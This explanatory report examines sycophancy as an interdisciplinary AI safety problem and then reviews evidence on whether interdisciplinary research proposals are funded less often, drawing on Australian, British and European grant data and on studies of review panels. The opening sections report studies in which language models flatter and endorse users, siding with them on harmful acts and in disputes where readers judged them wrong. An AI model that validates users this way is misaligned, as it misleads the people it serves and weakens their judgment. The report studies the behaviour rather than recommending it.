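# Interdisciplinary AI safety problems: why they struggle for funding and academic attention, and how to count the people working on them

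## What counts as an interdisciplinary safety problem, and what neglectedness means

An *interdisciplinary safety problem* is a way AI systems can cause harm that no single discipline has the methods to both measure and fix. AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, takes many of its methods from machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems by fitting them to data. Some harms, though, depend on the user as much as on the system. One example is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the situation warrants, though researchers draw the exact boundary in different places. Training a chatbot to flatter less requires machine learning, while finding out how its flattery affected a man who had just fallen out with his brother requires psychology.

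### What flattery does to users

Much of what researchers know about how sycophancy affects ordinary people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The paper first measures how often 11 large language models, the text-trained models behind chatbots, endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only responses that gave a clear verdict. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral that anyone can download.

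The prompts came in three sets. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted against the poster in every post selected, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models' endorsement rate was 47%.

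The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. This makes most sense as a gap in percentage points, because the paper's charts plot each model's difference from the human rate, and that rate is zero on the Reddit posts, so a percentage increase can't be calculated for them. On that reading, the models endorsed the user in roughly 87% of advice requests, compared with 39% for people.

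Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested how such answers affect people. All three were preregistered, meaning that their plans were filed before data collection. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which others had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot. The table gives the change among participants who got sycophantic replies, relative to those who got non-sycophantic ones.

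| Experiment | Participants | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or as AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about the participant's own conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The live chat has the smallest effects and is the closest of the three to ordinary use, so its figures are the safer guide. The effects are about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale, which is substantial for a single conversation.

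Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In both the warm-or-neutral experiment and the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Two obvious remedies, using a cooler tone and presenting the reply as AI-written, did not reduce the effect on participants' judgment, although those who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it.

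The experiments support only limited conclusions because Cheng and colleagues measured mostly intentions, after one session, among English speakers in one country. They left out a neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore compare a chatbot that validates with one that disapproves, and some of the gap may come from disapproval making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues also examined one behaviour, the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault in these messages, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group.

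### What each discipline can do, and where it stops

Machine learning researchers can ask how a model comes to behave this way. Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. It first learns to predict general text, then to imitate curated example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then to produce the kind of answer people prefer when they compare two. For the last stage, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model on the human comparisons and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

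Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this stage makes matters worse. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Let *g* be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not, let *r* be the answer's reward, and let *β* stand for how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Then, in an idealised version of the training,

change in the probability of endorsing = Cov(*g*, e^(*βr*)) / E[e^(*βr*)]

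where the covariance and the average run over the answers the model would have given before this stage. Sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-reward ones. If the push is gentle, it is enough to compare average rewards. The authors did so with public reward models, scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and found that agreement earned more on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy went up on those prompts and down on the others.

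In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue against blaming human raters for sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on each of three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, for nine comparisons in total. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. If this holds more widely, developers' choice of data is more to blame than users' tastes. It may not, because the models are small and a sizable portion of their fine-tuning data came from larger models that had been through preference training themselves.

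The two results conflict less than they appear to, since a reward that favours correction on most prompts can easily leave the total flat or lower. Measurement may also explain some of the disagreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which compares 13 model checkpoints, notes that a model can change its answer because the user's claim had a large effect or because its preference for its original answer was weak. The usual tests do not distinguish between these two causes.

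None of this work shows whether anyone is harmed. Its clearest definitions also require a false belief to test against, and a benchmark can't score a belief like "I was right to stop answering his calls" as false.

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems, study the problem in terms of reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recounts the field's long-standing distinction between misuse (relying on unreliable automation) and disuse (not relying on automation that works). The goal is trust that matches what the system can do. For chatbots, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI output and underreliance as rejecting correct output. A review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* found underreliance more common, so a warning that made people distrust chatbots in general could do harm by leading them to reject correct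 answers. These definitions also assume that there is a correct answer, which personal advice often lacks. In the labelling experiment, trust and influence did not change together, so a remedy that lowers trust may not reduce influence.

Product designers control the interface, and product teams choose what the company counts as success. Suppose a team shows two versions of a chatbot to two random groups of users and keeps the one that more people return to. Figures from Cheng and colleagues suggest that the team would keep the sycophantic one. This could happen without any intent to harm, because the team's measure of success improves as the harm grows. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 after it made ChatGPT too flattering, so companies can reverse course, at least when the flattery is blatant. It is less clear whether they have reason to look for subtler flattery. An anonymous respondent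 to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that deployers have methods to reduce overreliance and "reasons and incentives not to do so". That is one person's opinion, but it fits the experimental results.

Social scientists measure the effects on people, and sometimes find that a harm works differently than an engineer would guess. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues on political topics such as gun control. A chatbot instructed to validate its user made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The same chatbot without the instruction did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which suggests less reason for alarm about default settings. The third experiment separated validation from facts, and agreeable and disagreeable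 chatbots differed in their effect on extremity only when they supplied facts. A developer who removed the compliments but left the one-sided selection of facts would probably have missed the cause of the more extreme attitudes. Rathje's group was able to show this, but had no power to change how any company trains its models.

### Methods side by side and methods combined

Having all these people work on one problem does not by itself make the work interdisciplinary. In *multidisciplinary* work, each discipline applies its methods separately. For example, a machine learning group publishes sycophancy rates and a psychology group publishes on flattery, but neither needs the other's results. *Interdisciplinary* work integrates the methods, so one discipline's findings become part of the other's procedure.

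The *Science* study is interdisciplinary in this sense. Its researchers came from computer science and psychology at Stanford and from the HCI institute at Carnegie Mellon, and they made sure that the chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Without the computational work, the psychological work might have described a chatbot that nobody uses. The study measures the problem but does not try to fix it.

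Testing a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues would require a fuller combination of psychology and machine learning. They suspect that reward models favour agreement more strongly when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because people who hold a misconception will prefer answers that share it. To test this, researchers would have to recruit raters, establish what they believe, randomly assign them to judge their own prompts or other people's, train a reward model on each set of ratings, and compare the resulting chatbots. A psychologist could run the first half and a machine learning engineer the second, but the experiment only works if a single design covers both.

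Calls for such collaborations are older than today's chatbots. Irving and Askell (2019) wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* at OpenAI, which hoped to make AI systems do what people want by asking people many questions and training on the answers. But people answer inconsistently, lack knowledge and have biases. One proposed remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner. Whether debate leads to true answers depends on the judge. Good judges might reach conclusions they could not have reached alone, but bad judges might reward the side that best appealed to their prejudices. Nobody knew whether most people would be good judges.

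Language models of the time could not hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. Testing debate this way is a social science experiment, and they did not think a machine learning background was enough to run one. Their own informal attempts support this. In one expert debate on a computer science question, the lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed, and the judge believed the liar. Irving and Askell acknowledged that better-designed experiments could also mislead. For example, human debaters may be poor liars, in which case honesty would win for a reason that does not apply to machines.

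The proposal starts out multidisciplinary, with human experiments running beside the engineering, and the two were expected to merge later into "a large interdisciplinary project", possibly with tens of thousands of participants. OpenAI said in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), its announcement of the paper, that it was hiring social scientists full time. Others have wanted a wider range of methods. Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss, in a *Nature* comment excerpted in Experientia's *AI's social sciences deficit*, called it misguided to frame social issues only in quantitative terms. These statements show that insiders and critics saw a gap, but not how large it was or whether it has since closed.

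### Neglectedness, and the units for counting people

A problem's *neglectedness* is how few people or how little money it receives, and it is used as a sign of how much one more person or dollar would add. If five researchers work on one problem and 500 work on another that does equal harm, the first is more neglected. A funder may infer that a sixth researcher on the first problem would achieve more than a 501st on the second, though this inference depends on assumptions that can fail.

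The example assumes that someone knows there are five. *Headcount* is the number of people who do any work on a problem, however little time they spend on it. The *Science* study has six authors, so its headcount is six. One *full-time equivalent* (FTE) is the working time of one full-time job. If one author had worked on the study full-time for a year and the other five had each worked on it one day a week, the total would be 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 FTE, a third of the headcount.

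*Adjacent staff* are people whose main job is something else but whose work bears on the problem, such as a designer who decides how a chatbot asks for ratings, or a psychologist who studies why people apologise and has never worked with a language model. A company with three sycophancy researchers and forty product designers has either three or forty-three people on the problem, depending on whether adjacent staff are counted. This choice matters little for a problem that belongs to one discipline, but designers are part of both the sycophancy problem and any solution to it, so whether they are counted can determine whether the problem seems neglected.

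Funding raises similar doubts. The funding statement of the *Science* study lists a single source, a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation for its first author. Shapira and colleagues, whose paper stays within machine learning, acknowledge the same foundation, the Office of Naval Research and two private funders. Two papers are too few to establish a pattern, and a survey experiment may be cheap to run. But they illustrate the first of two questions, which is whether work that crosses disciplines is underfunded and, if so, why. The second is how to count the people who do it.

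## Grant records: are interdisciplinary proposals funded less often?

A researcher needs records of both rejected and funded proposals to find out whether funders reject interdisciplinary work more often than other work. Most studies of research funding have had only the published lists of funded proposals. If few interdisciplinary projects appear on such a list, reviewers may have turned them down, or hardly anyone may have proposed them.

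The Australian Research Council, a national funder of university research, made a better test possible by providing anonymised data on every application to its Discovery Programme over five years. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) compares the funded and rejected proposals and finds that proposals were less likely to be funded the more evenly they spread across fields and the further apart those fields were. The difference is moderate, and its cause has not been established.

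### Every application to one Australian scheme

The Discovery Programme suits the question because a single annual competition covers fundamental research in every field, from the creative arts to physics. Most medical research, and research with industry partners, goes through other schemes. Between 2010 and 2014, the programme received 18,476 proposals and funded around 15 to 20% of them.

Bromham and colleagues used field codes to judge how interdisciplinary a proposal was. They didn't rely on whether applicants called their work interdisciplinary, because people use the word loosely and may use or avoid it depending on what they think reviewers like. Every applicant has to choose at least one of 1,238 codes and say what percentage of the project belongs to each. The codes form a tree. "Phylogeny and comparative analysis", for example, is one of 12 fields within evolutionary biology, which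 is one of nine groups within biological sciences.

Bromham and colleagues measure a proposal's *interdisciplinary distance*, a score from 0 to 1 for how evenly it is spread over research fields and how far apart those fields are. They adapted the score from a measure ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different conservation areas, replacing the species with research fields and the evolutionary tree with the tree of codes.

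Take a proposal with *n* codes. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of the project in field *i*, and let *d*ᵢⱼ be the separation between fields *i* and *j* on the tree, from 0 for the same field to 1 for fields with no branch in common. The ecologists' measure then comes to

distance = Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ / (1 − 1/*n*)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of fields. A proposal with only one code scores 0. Suppose a proposal on sycophancy is half machine learning and half psychology, and treat the two as having no branch in common. Its distance is (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 1, the maximum. If psychology made up only a fifth of the project, the distance would be (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.64. An even split between two closely related fields, with a separation of 0.3, would score just 0.3.

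The score describes the project, not the team, so one person planning a study that needs both psychology and computing can score higher than five computer scientists planning one that needs only computing. In the Australian data, the distance score was almost uncorrelated with the number of lead researchers (rank correlation 0.09).

To relate distance to funding, Bromham and colleagues fitted a generalised linear mixed model, a form of regression that can handle a yes-or-no outcome and allow for groupings in the data, such as the year of application. The line they published is

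logit(success) = −1.355 − 0.403 × distance

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. At distance 0, the odds of funding are therefore e^(−1.355) = 0.258, and the probability is 0.258 / 1.258, or about 20.5%. At distance 1, the odds are e^(−1.758) = 0.172, and the probability is 14.7%. The sycophancy proposal with one-fifth psychology would have a 16.6% chance of being funded.

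So the odds of funding fall by a third from distance 0 to distance 1. Someone who always submitted proposals at distance 0 would need about five attempts for each grant, while someone at distance 1 would need nearly seven. The P value is about one in 90 billion, which makes chance alone a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether distance itself caused the rejections.

Bromham and colleagues checked whether narrow proposals succeeded more often because strong universities submitted them. Research-intensive universities won more often, but they hardly differed from the rest in how interdisciplinary their proposals were, and accounting for the institution left the slope almost unchanged at −0.39. The slope also persisted after accounting for the year, the number of codes and the main research field. Large teams can't explain the gap either, because proposals with more lead researchers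 did slightly better.

Averaging between fields probably doesn't explain the gap. Suppose reviewers funded 25% of history proposals and 15% of engineering proposals, and funded proposals that mixed the two at a rate in between. Working together would then lower historians' success rate and raise engineers'. Across all fields, distance would lower success where funding rates are high and raise it where they are low. In the Australian data, distance lowered success in nearly all fields.

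The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the lower success rates either. Bromham and colleagues searched the proposals' titles and summaries for words such as "interdisciplinary" and "cross-disciplinary", and proposals that used them had higher distance scores and lower success rates.

The funding gap is too small to explain severe neglect by itself. Even if all of it were unfair, closing it would raise awards to the most interdisciplinary proposals by only about 40%. If a problem receives a tenth of the work it deserves, most of the shortfall would have to arise elsewhere, quite possibly before anyone writes a proposal. Bromham and colleagues mention that researchers who expect bias may not apply to open competitions at all, a loss that data on submitted proposals would miss.

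The data also cover one country and end in 2014, years before today's chatbots. They are a reasonable guide to how a sycophancy researcher might fare when applying to a national research council with a similar procedure, but a much weaker guide for one paid by an AI company or a private foundation.

### Bias or weaker proposals

LSE Impact Blog's *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* (2016) gives two main explanations for the Australian result. Reviewers with no experience of interdisciplinary research may be judging it unfairly, or the proposals may be weaker. The regression can't distinguish between these because its only measure of a proposal's quality is the funding decision, which is also the outcome to be explained.

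Both readings are plausible. A council may send a proposal to reviewers who understand only parts of it, and an unusual combination of fields takes more explaining than a familiar one. For *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) observed grant panels and interviewed their members, and found that individual assessments tended to be partial in this way. An independent report published by UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, lists a struggle to "suitably assess and reward interdisciplinary research" among the key problems with peer review.

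But working across fields is also difficult. People have to get to know each other, learn each other's vocabulary and agree on what they are trying to find out. A team that has just met may write a vaguer plan than one that has worked together for years, and a reviewer who marks it down for vagueness isn't biased. Interdisciplinary projects may also produce fewer papers, or outputs that are harder to count, such as shared data and lasting collaborations. Whether a low mark for such a project is fair then depends on which outputs the funder wanted.

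These explanations can also reinforce each other. If applicants believe that reviewers dislike interdisciplinary work, the best researchers may put their strongest ideas into conventional proposals and submit riskier, interdisciplinary ones only when they have time to spare. The interdisciplinary proposals would then be weaker because applicants expected bias.

Comparing how funded projects turn out can partly test whether reviewers demand more of interdisciplinary proposals. If they do, the interdisciplinary projects they fund should do better than the others. If the standard is the same, the two kinds should do about equally well, at least among proposals that only just got funded. Bromham and colleagues report that some studies find interdisciplinary work has greater impact and others find no advantage. The test also needs a fair measure of success, and citations, the usual measure, may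 be biased against interdisciplinary work.

### Single proposals and whole careers

British data on investigators look more encouraging than Australian data on proposals. The UK has seven research councils, each responsible for its own disciplines. Among investigators with at least two grants, the share who had won grants from more than one council rose from about 17% in 2006 to 26% in 2018.

Researchers at rich universities with large teams win more grants whatever they study, so comparing investigators who crossed councils with all others would be misleading. A fairer comparison pairs each investigator who crossed councils between 2006 and 2010 with a single-council investigator whose university, grants, teams and publication record were similar. In 709 such pairs, the investigators who had crossed councils won more grants and more money between 2011 and 2018 than their matches.

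This doesn't contradict the Australian result. Suppose one researcher submits twelve interdisciplinary proposals, each with a 15% chance of funding, and another submits eight conventional ones, each with a 20% chance. The first can expect 1.8 grants and the second 1.6, even though each of the first researcher's proposals was less likely to be funded. The British records contain no rejected proposals, so we can't tell from them whether people who cross councils succeed by applying more often. These people may also write better applications after years of explaining their work to people outside their field.

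The two sets of data also measure different things. A biologist with one purely biological grant and one purely medical grant has funding from two councils, but neither proposal need score high on the Australian measure. That biologist could benefit from having two funders to approach without ever submitting a mixed proposal. Everyone in the British pairs had also already won at least one grant, so the comparison excludes a young researcher whose first few interdisciplinary proposals failed and who then left for another job. The British result is good news for established interdisciplinary researchers, but it gives newcomers little reason for confidence.

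The British data also allow a test for bias based on how funded projects turned out. In a separate set of 958 pairs, investigators who crossed councils published about as many papers per project as their counterparts but received fewer citations. If biased reviewers had let through only exceptional interdisciplinary projects, those projects should have received more citations. This is only weak evidence against bias, because the citation count stopped five years after publication and interdisciplinary papers may take longer to be cited.

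### A funder without disciplinary panels

If unsuitable reviewers cause the gap, it should shrink when a funder chooses reviewers differently. Funders usually divide proposals among panels for physics, chemistry and so on, so a proposal that combines those two fields has to compete in one panel or the other. European Cooperation in Science and Technology (COST), which pays for research networks across countries, puts all its proposals in one pool. Applicants name up to five research areas, and COST uses these to find reviewers with matching expertise.

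Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, examined 5,330 evaluations by 3,050 reviewers of 1,928 proposals to five COST calls between March 2015 and September 2017. They found that the degree of interdisciplinarity had a negligible and statistically insignificant effect, both across scientific fields and across reviewers from different disciplines. They also found no "turf wars", in which reviewers defend their own discipline against outsiders.

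A study can find no effect simply because it is too small. With only 1,928 proposals, even the Australian gap would have been barely detectable, because its test statistic would have fallen from 6.8 to about 2.2, just above the usual threshold of about 2. But Seeber and colleagues analysed evaluation scores, which carry more information than a yes or no, and they describe the effect as negligible in size as well as statistically insignificant, so it seems unlikely that they missed a large penalty.

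The COST result counts somewhat against the idea that interdisciplinary proposals are weaker everywhere. If they were, fair reviewers at COST should have given them lower scores too. The result is weaker evidence that the absence of disciplinary panels made the difference, because COST also differs from the Australian council in what it funds, who applies and what reviewers look for. Breadth, for example, may be more of an advantage in a network than in a single research project. Isolating the effect of panels would require sending the same proposals through both systems. *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* (Seeber, 2022), a short account of the study for general readers, leaves open whether the finding would hold for grants to individuals or small teams, or for national funders. Most grants for research on sycophancy would probably be of those kinds.

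The term "panel-free" may also be misleading. Slides by BELSPO (2021), Belgium's federal science policy office, describe a second step at COST in which temporary review panels checked the reviewers' marks, settled disagreements and ranked the proposals. COST removed these panels in March 2026, according to the history of changes in its *Submission, Evaluation, Selection and Approval* (2026). If similar panels operated during the calls that Seeber and colleagues studied, the system was panel-free only in the sense that it had no panels organised by discipline.

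A little more evidence suggests that reviewers don't give low scores just because a proposal comes from outside their field. *Applicants as reviewers*, an evaluation of a procedure in which applicants assess each other's proposals, found that reviewers from outside a proposal's discipline gave only minimally higher scores than those from inside it. The scheme was interdisciplinary, so its applicants may be unusually open to other fields.

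### The British attempt at a remedy

In May 2023, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings the seven councils together, tried a more elaborate solution by launching the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode pilot. This £65 million scheme was for interdisciplinary projects with no obvious home in any single council. "Responsive mode" means that applicants choose the topic. *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pilot worked and its results.

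The pilot addressed two suspected obstacles, one of them administrative. A project that spans several councils normally needs a lead council whose disciplines make up at least 51% of it. A project split evenly between machine learning and psychology, the most interdisciplinary arrangement on the Australian measure, has no such lead. Applicants told the evaluators that under the pilot they no longer had to skew a project towards a dominant council.

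The other obstacle was reviewing. The complaint is that each reviewer assesses a project from one discipline and nobody judges what the combination adds, though Davé and colleagues call the evidence for this anecdotal. UKRI therefore recruited an Interdisciplinary Assessment College of about 300 people with experience of such research, from more than 1,300 applicants. It trained the members, partly on worked examples, and let them decide in panels without written reviews from outside specialists.

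Applicants first submitted a short outline, which three college members assessed. Those with the best outlines submitted a full application. A panel discussed each application and agreed on a score from 1 to 10 and a quality band. There were ten panel areas, one for each pairing of five broad domains, such as social sciences with engineering and physical sciences. Senior college members called rovers watched several panels to check whether they applied the same standards.

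| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines submitted | 979 | 576 |
| Outlines assessed | 899 | 535 |
| Invited to apply in full | 175 | 100 |
| Full applications submitted | 170 | 98 |
| Awards | 36 | 32 |
| Awards as a share of outlines submitted | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Awards as a share of full applications | 21% | 33% |

UKRI's success rate of 3.7% is far below the 14.7% that the Australian line gives for the most interdisciplinary proposals, but it depended almost entirely on how many people applied, because the budget allowed for up to 36 awards in each round. If 200 outlines had arrived, the same 36 awards would have meant a rate of 18%. The low rate therefore isn't evidence that funders don't want interdisciplinary research.

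Testing for bias also requires a comparison between groups, but the pilot had no single-discipline proposals because UKRI excluded projects that didn't cross councils. The Australian figures come from a competition that included both kinds. They also refer to complete proposals, whereas the pilot began with outlines, which took little effort to write and which some applicants used to try out unusual ideas. The pilot's 21% success rate at the full stage isn't comparable either, because the weaker outlines had already been eliminated.

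The number does show that many more people wanted this money than could have it. Several applicants told the evaluators they had long-standing ideas they had been unable to fund, and some of these had failed elsewhere because they didn't fit the funder's criteria. This supports the suspicion that many interdisciplinary projects are dropped before they reach a council's records.

But not all of the 979 outlines were good projects that lacked funding. Assessors put 51% of the first-round outlines they considered in the bottom band, for proposals that did not meet the required standard. Panels reported that many of these were multidisciplinary rather than interdisciplinary, applying a tool such as AI to another field with little integration between the two. An AI safety proposal in which a machine learning group supplies a chatbot and psychologists test it on volunteers could easily end up in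 the same band unless it integrated their methods.

The full stage better shows how scarce the money was. In round one, 45 applications in the top two bands remained in contention for awards. UKRI funded all 18 in the highest band, then put the other 27 in random order and had enough money for the first 18, which left nine unfunded. About 37 more were in the next band, which UKRI defined as high-standard work that it should consider funding, and none were funded. In round two, the budget covered exactly the top two bands, and about 29 applications in the next band went unfunded. Over the two rounds, the pilot turned away roughly 75 applications that its own assessors thought were good, and the budget would have forced it to do so even if the assessors had no bias.

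### What the caps did to the success rate

UKRI had not expected to process so many outlines again, and in round two it limited how many each institution could submit. Universities then held internal competitions to choose which to send. About 1,060 applications entered these competitions, and 576 reached UKRI.

The success rate in UKRI's figures rose by half, from 3.7% to 5.6%, mostly because many applications were rejected in internal competitions, which those figures leave out. The 32 awards were 3.0% of the 1,060 applications that entered the internal competitions, a lower success rate than in round one.

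Caps save work for assessors, and for applicants who would have lost anyway, but they hide part of the selection from research like the Australian study. A university's committee might favour applications from its strongest departments, or find it hard to compare a project on art and medicine with one on robotics. Any bias at that stage would not appear in the funder's records, even if the funder published every rejection.

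### Wide and narrow combinations within the pilot

Although the pilot had no single-discipline proposals, some of its combinations were wider than others. Chemistry and environmental science have more in common than engineering and the arts. If assessors penalised distance, applications that joined the sciences to the humanities or social sciences should have done worse than those that joined two sciences. Adding up the figures that Davé and colleagues give for each panel area over both rounds produces this comparison:

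| Main fields combined | Outlines assessed | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two areas of science, engineering or medicine | 667 | 31 | 4.6% |
| One of those areas with arts, humanities or social sciences | 664 | 34 | 5.1% |
| Arts and humanities with social sciences | 103 | 3 | 2.9% |

Combinations of distant fields did at least as well as combinations of closely related ones. Social sciences with engineering and physical sciences won 11 awards from 187 outlines (5.9%), and a proposal on sycophancy would most likely have gone to that pairing. The low rate for arts and humanities with social sciences is based on three awards, and two more would have made it about equal to the others.

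The success rates in the table are similar partly because UKRI deliberately evened them out between panels, so they don't show that trained assessors had removed the distance penalty. In round one, UKRI promoted 44 outlines from the second band to the full stage, 33 to balance the panels and 11 to balance success rates across protected characteristics and regions. It also gave each panel a quota for the highest band. A panel that marked every wide combination harshly would therefore still have had some of its proposals promoted. This is a good remedy for applicants, but it makes the success rates a poor test of how assessors judge distance without such corrections.

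The table also reflects the scheme's eligibility rule, which required every project to span at least two councils. The sciences have five councils and the arts, humanities and social sciences have two, so scientists had more council boundaries their projects could cross. A collaboration between musicians and linguists would fall within one council and couldn't apply, while one between chemists and atmospheric chemists could. Davé and colleagues acknowledge that musicians and linguists may be further apart intellectually. The pilot defined interdisciplinarity by council boundaries, and the boundaries would be different under a tree of field codes.

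### Whether the new panels judged better

Davé and colleagues conclude that panel discussion led to fairer and more robust assessment. They base this partly on the scores, but they present the scores as stronger evidence than they are.

At the outline stage of round one, each application received one score for interdisciplinarity and another for novelty and timeliness. In several panels, the interdisciplinarity scores varied more than the novelty and timeliness scores, most of all in the panel that combined engineering and physical sciences with arts and humanities. The evaluators suggest that assessors understood interdisciplinarity differently. They may be right, since applicants and assessors found the definition confusing in both rounds. But these were final scores for different applications, so they would also vary if some applications were more interdisciplinary than others.

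At later stages the evaluators compared the average of the three assessors' initial scores with the score the panel agreed on after discussion. The agreed scores were more spread out, and the report treats this as a sign that discussion helped panels tell good applications from weaker ones. Some of the extra spread is due to arithmetic, because an average of three scores reaches 10 only if all three assessors give a 10. Averages therefore bunch towards the middle, while a panel that picks one number can reach the extremes more easily. Discussion could also have separated the applications for bad reasons, such as one confident specialist persuading the others, which interviewees said happened occasionally.

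The stronger evidence is that the people involved mostly liked the process. Of the college members surveyed after the full stage of round two, 98% agreed that panels had enough time to reach a consensus, compared with only 58% at that round's outline stage. Applicants said that trained assessors gave them confidence in a fair hearing. Perceptions of fairness matter if fear of bias keeps people from applying. But favorable perceptions don't show that the panels chose better projects than ordinary reviewers would have, and no one tested this by sending the same applications through ordinary review.

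Panel discussion may not be the only reason the results became more consistent between rounds. By round two UKRI had also rewritten its guidance, replaced two scores with one, retrained its assessors with real examples and introduced the caps, any of which could have contributed.

UKRI has closed the pilot, although it calls the scheme highly effective. The 68 funded projects may run until July 2028, and one of them, on children's agency in a world driven by AI, comes close to an interdisciplinary safety problem. Davé and colleagues see a strong case for keeping the trained college for future schemes because building it took so much effort. UKRI has set up a group to decide which of the pilot's methods to use elsewhere and has already adopted some of them in its policies.

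The evaluation also produced Signals of Interdisciplinary Focus in Text (SIFT), a tool that scores how interdisciplinary an application is from its wording. UKRI, unlike outside researchers, has the rejected applications to its ordinary schemes. It could repeat the Australian comparison on British proposals by running SIFT on both the rejected and the successful applications. If it also used reviewers' individual scores, it could check whether the lower marks come mainly from people outside a proposal's main field, which was not possible with the Australian data.

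## How reviewers, journals and employers judge work that crosses fields

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why work that crosses fields might fare badly. Reviewers may understand only part of it. They may prefer the standards of their own field. Funders may strengthen that preference by giving each discipline its own panel. Finally, the work may suffer because people from different fields need time to learn each other's language and have less to show in the meantime.

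Grant records can't show whether interdisciplinary proposals do worse because reviewers are biased or because the work is weaker. Other researchers have therefore observed review panels, randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, and examined what journals accept and whom universities hire.

### Reviewers who understand only part of a proposal

Gabriele Bammer, who wrote the LSE Impact Blog post on the Australian findings, gives an example from her own research on whether doctors could prescribe heroin to dependent users. The project needed demographers to estimate the number of users, philosophers to assess the ethics and economists to predict the effect on the illegal market. It also addressed a police concern that was on no discipline's agenda, that prescription would have a "honeypot effect". Only the economists' work would have been ground-breaking in its own discipline. A demographer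 reviewing the project would have seen a routine estimate and might have had no opinion on whether the team could combine the parts.

The complaint that reviewers disadvantage interdisciplinary work is old. According to *A measure of knowledge flow between specific fields*, Porter and Rossini found that reviewers were less likely to favour interdisciplinary proposals and blamed the lack of established peer groups. Adding reviewers is an obvious remedy, but *Peer Review of Team Science Research* says that covering every discipline in a large, multi-institution project would take 20 to 30 of them, and warns that funders may struggle to recruit so many. Even a panel of 30 specialists may not include anyone who can judge how the parts of the project fit together.

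In *Beyond blind faith*, Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006) describe how panels cope with partial knowledge. They conducted 81 interviews about 12 panels that awarded fellowships in five American humanities and social science competitions. Of these, 66 were with 49 panel members, some interviewed in two successive years, and 15 were with chairs and programme officers. They asked people to recall which proposals had risen or fallen during the discussion, and why.

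Panellists mostly deferred to whoever knew the subject. One historian wanted to challenge a colleague's verdict on a proposal about Russia, but gave way when the colleague said eleven books in Russian already covered the topic. An anthropologist felt unable to judge philosophy and left it to others. Panellists also tried to apply the standards of the applicant's discipline. A historian who asked every applicant for a hypothesis irritated another panellist, who thought some good projects had none.

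These habits suit proposals with a home discipline, and all the proposals in these competitions had one, though almost all borrowed from other fields. If a proposal were half psychology and half machine learning, the panel could defer to a psychologist on one half and an engineer on the other, each applying different standards, but it might have nobody to defer to on whether the halves belonged together. An art historian said that traditional art historians regard students who combine her field with anthropology as closet anthropologists, and that anthropologists often don't take them seriously.

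Panellists also relied on taste where they lacked expertise. A historian who compared cultures said he favoured proposals that did the same, and another gave extra points to proposals that looked beyond the West. Such judgments make the outcome for a proposal that crosses fields depend more on who is on the panel, which adds luck but not necessarily a consistent penalty.

All the panellists believed that their panels had found the most deserving proposals. Lamont and colleagues tried to explain that belief but did not test whether it was true. They had hoped to study disciplinary panels at the US National Science Foundation too, but the foundation's lawyers refused access. Without that comparison, their interviews can't show that deference or taste plays a larger part in mixed panels than in disciplinary ones.

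### Reviewers who prefer their own field's standards

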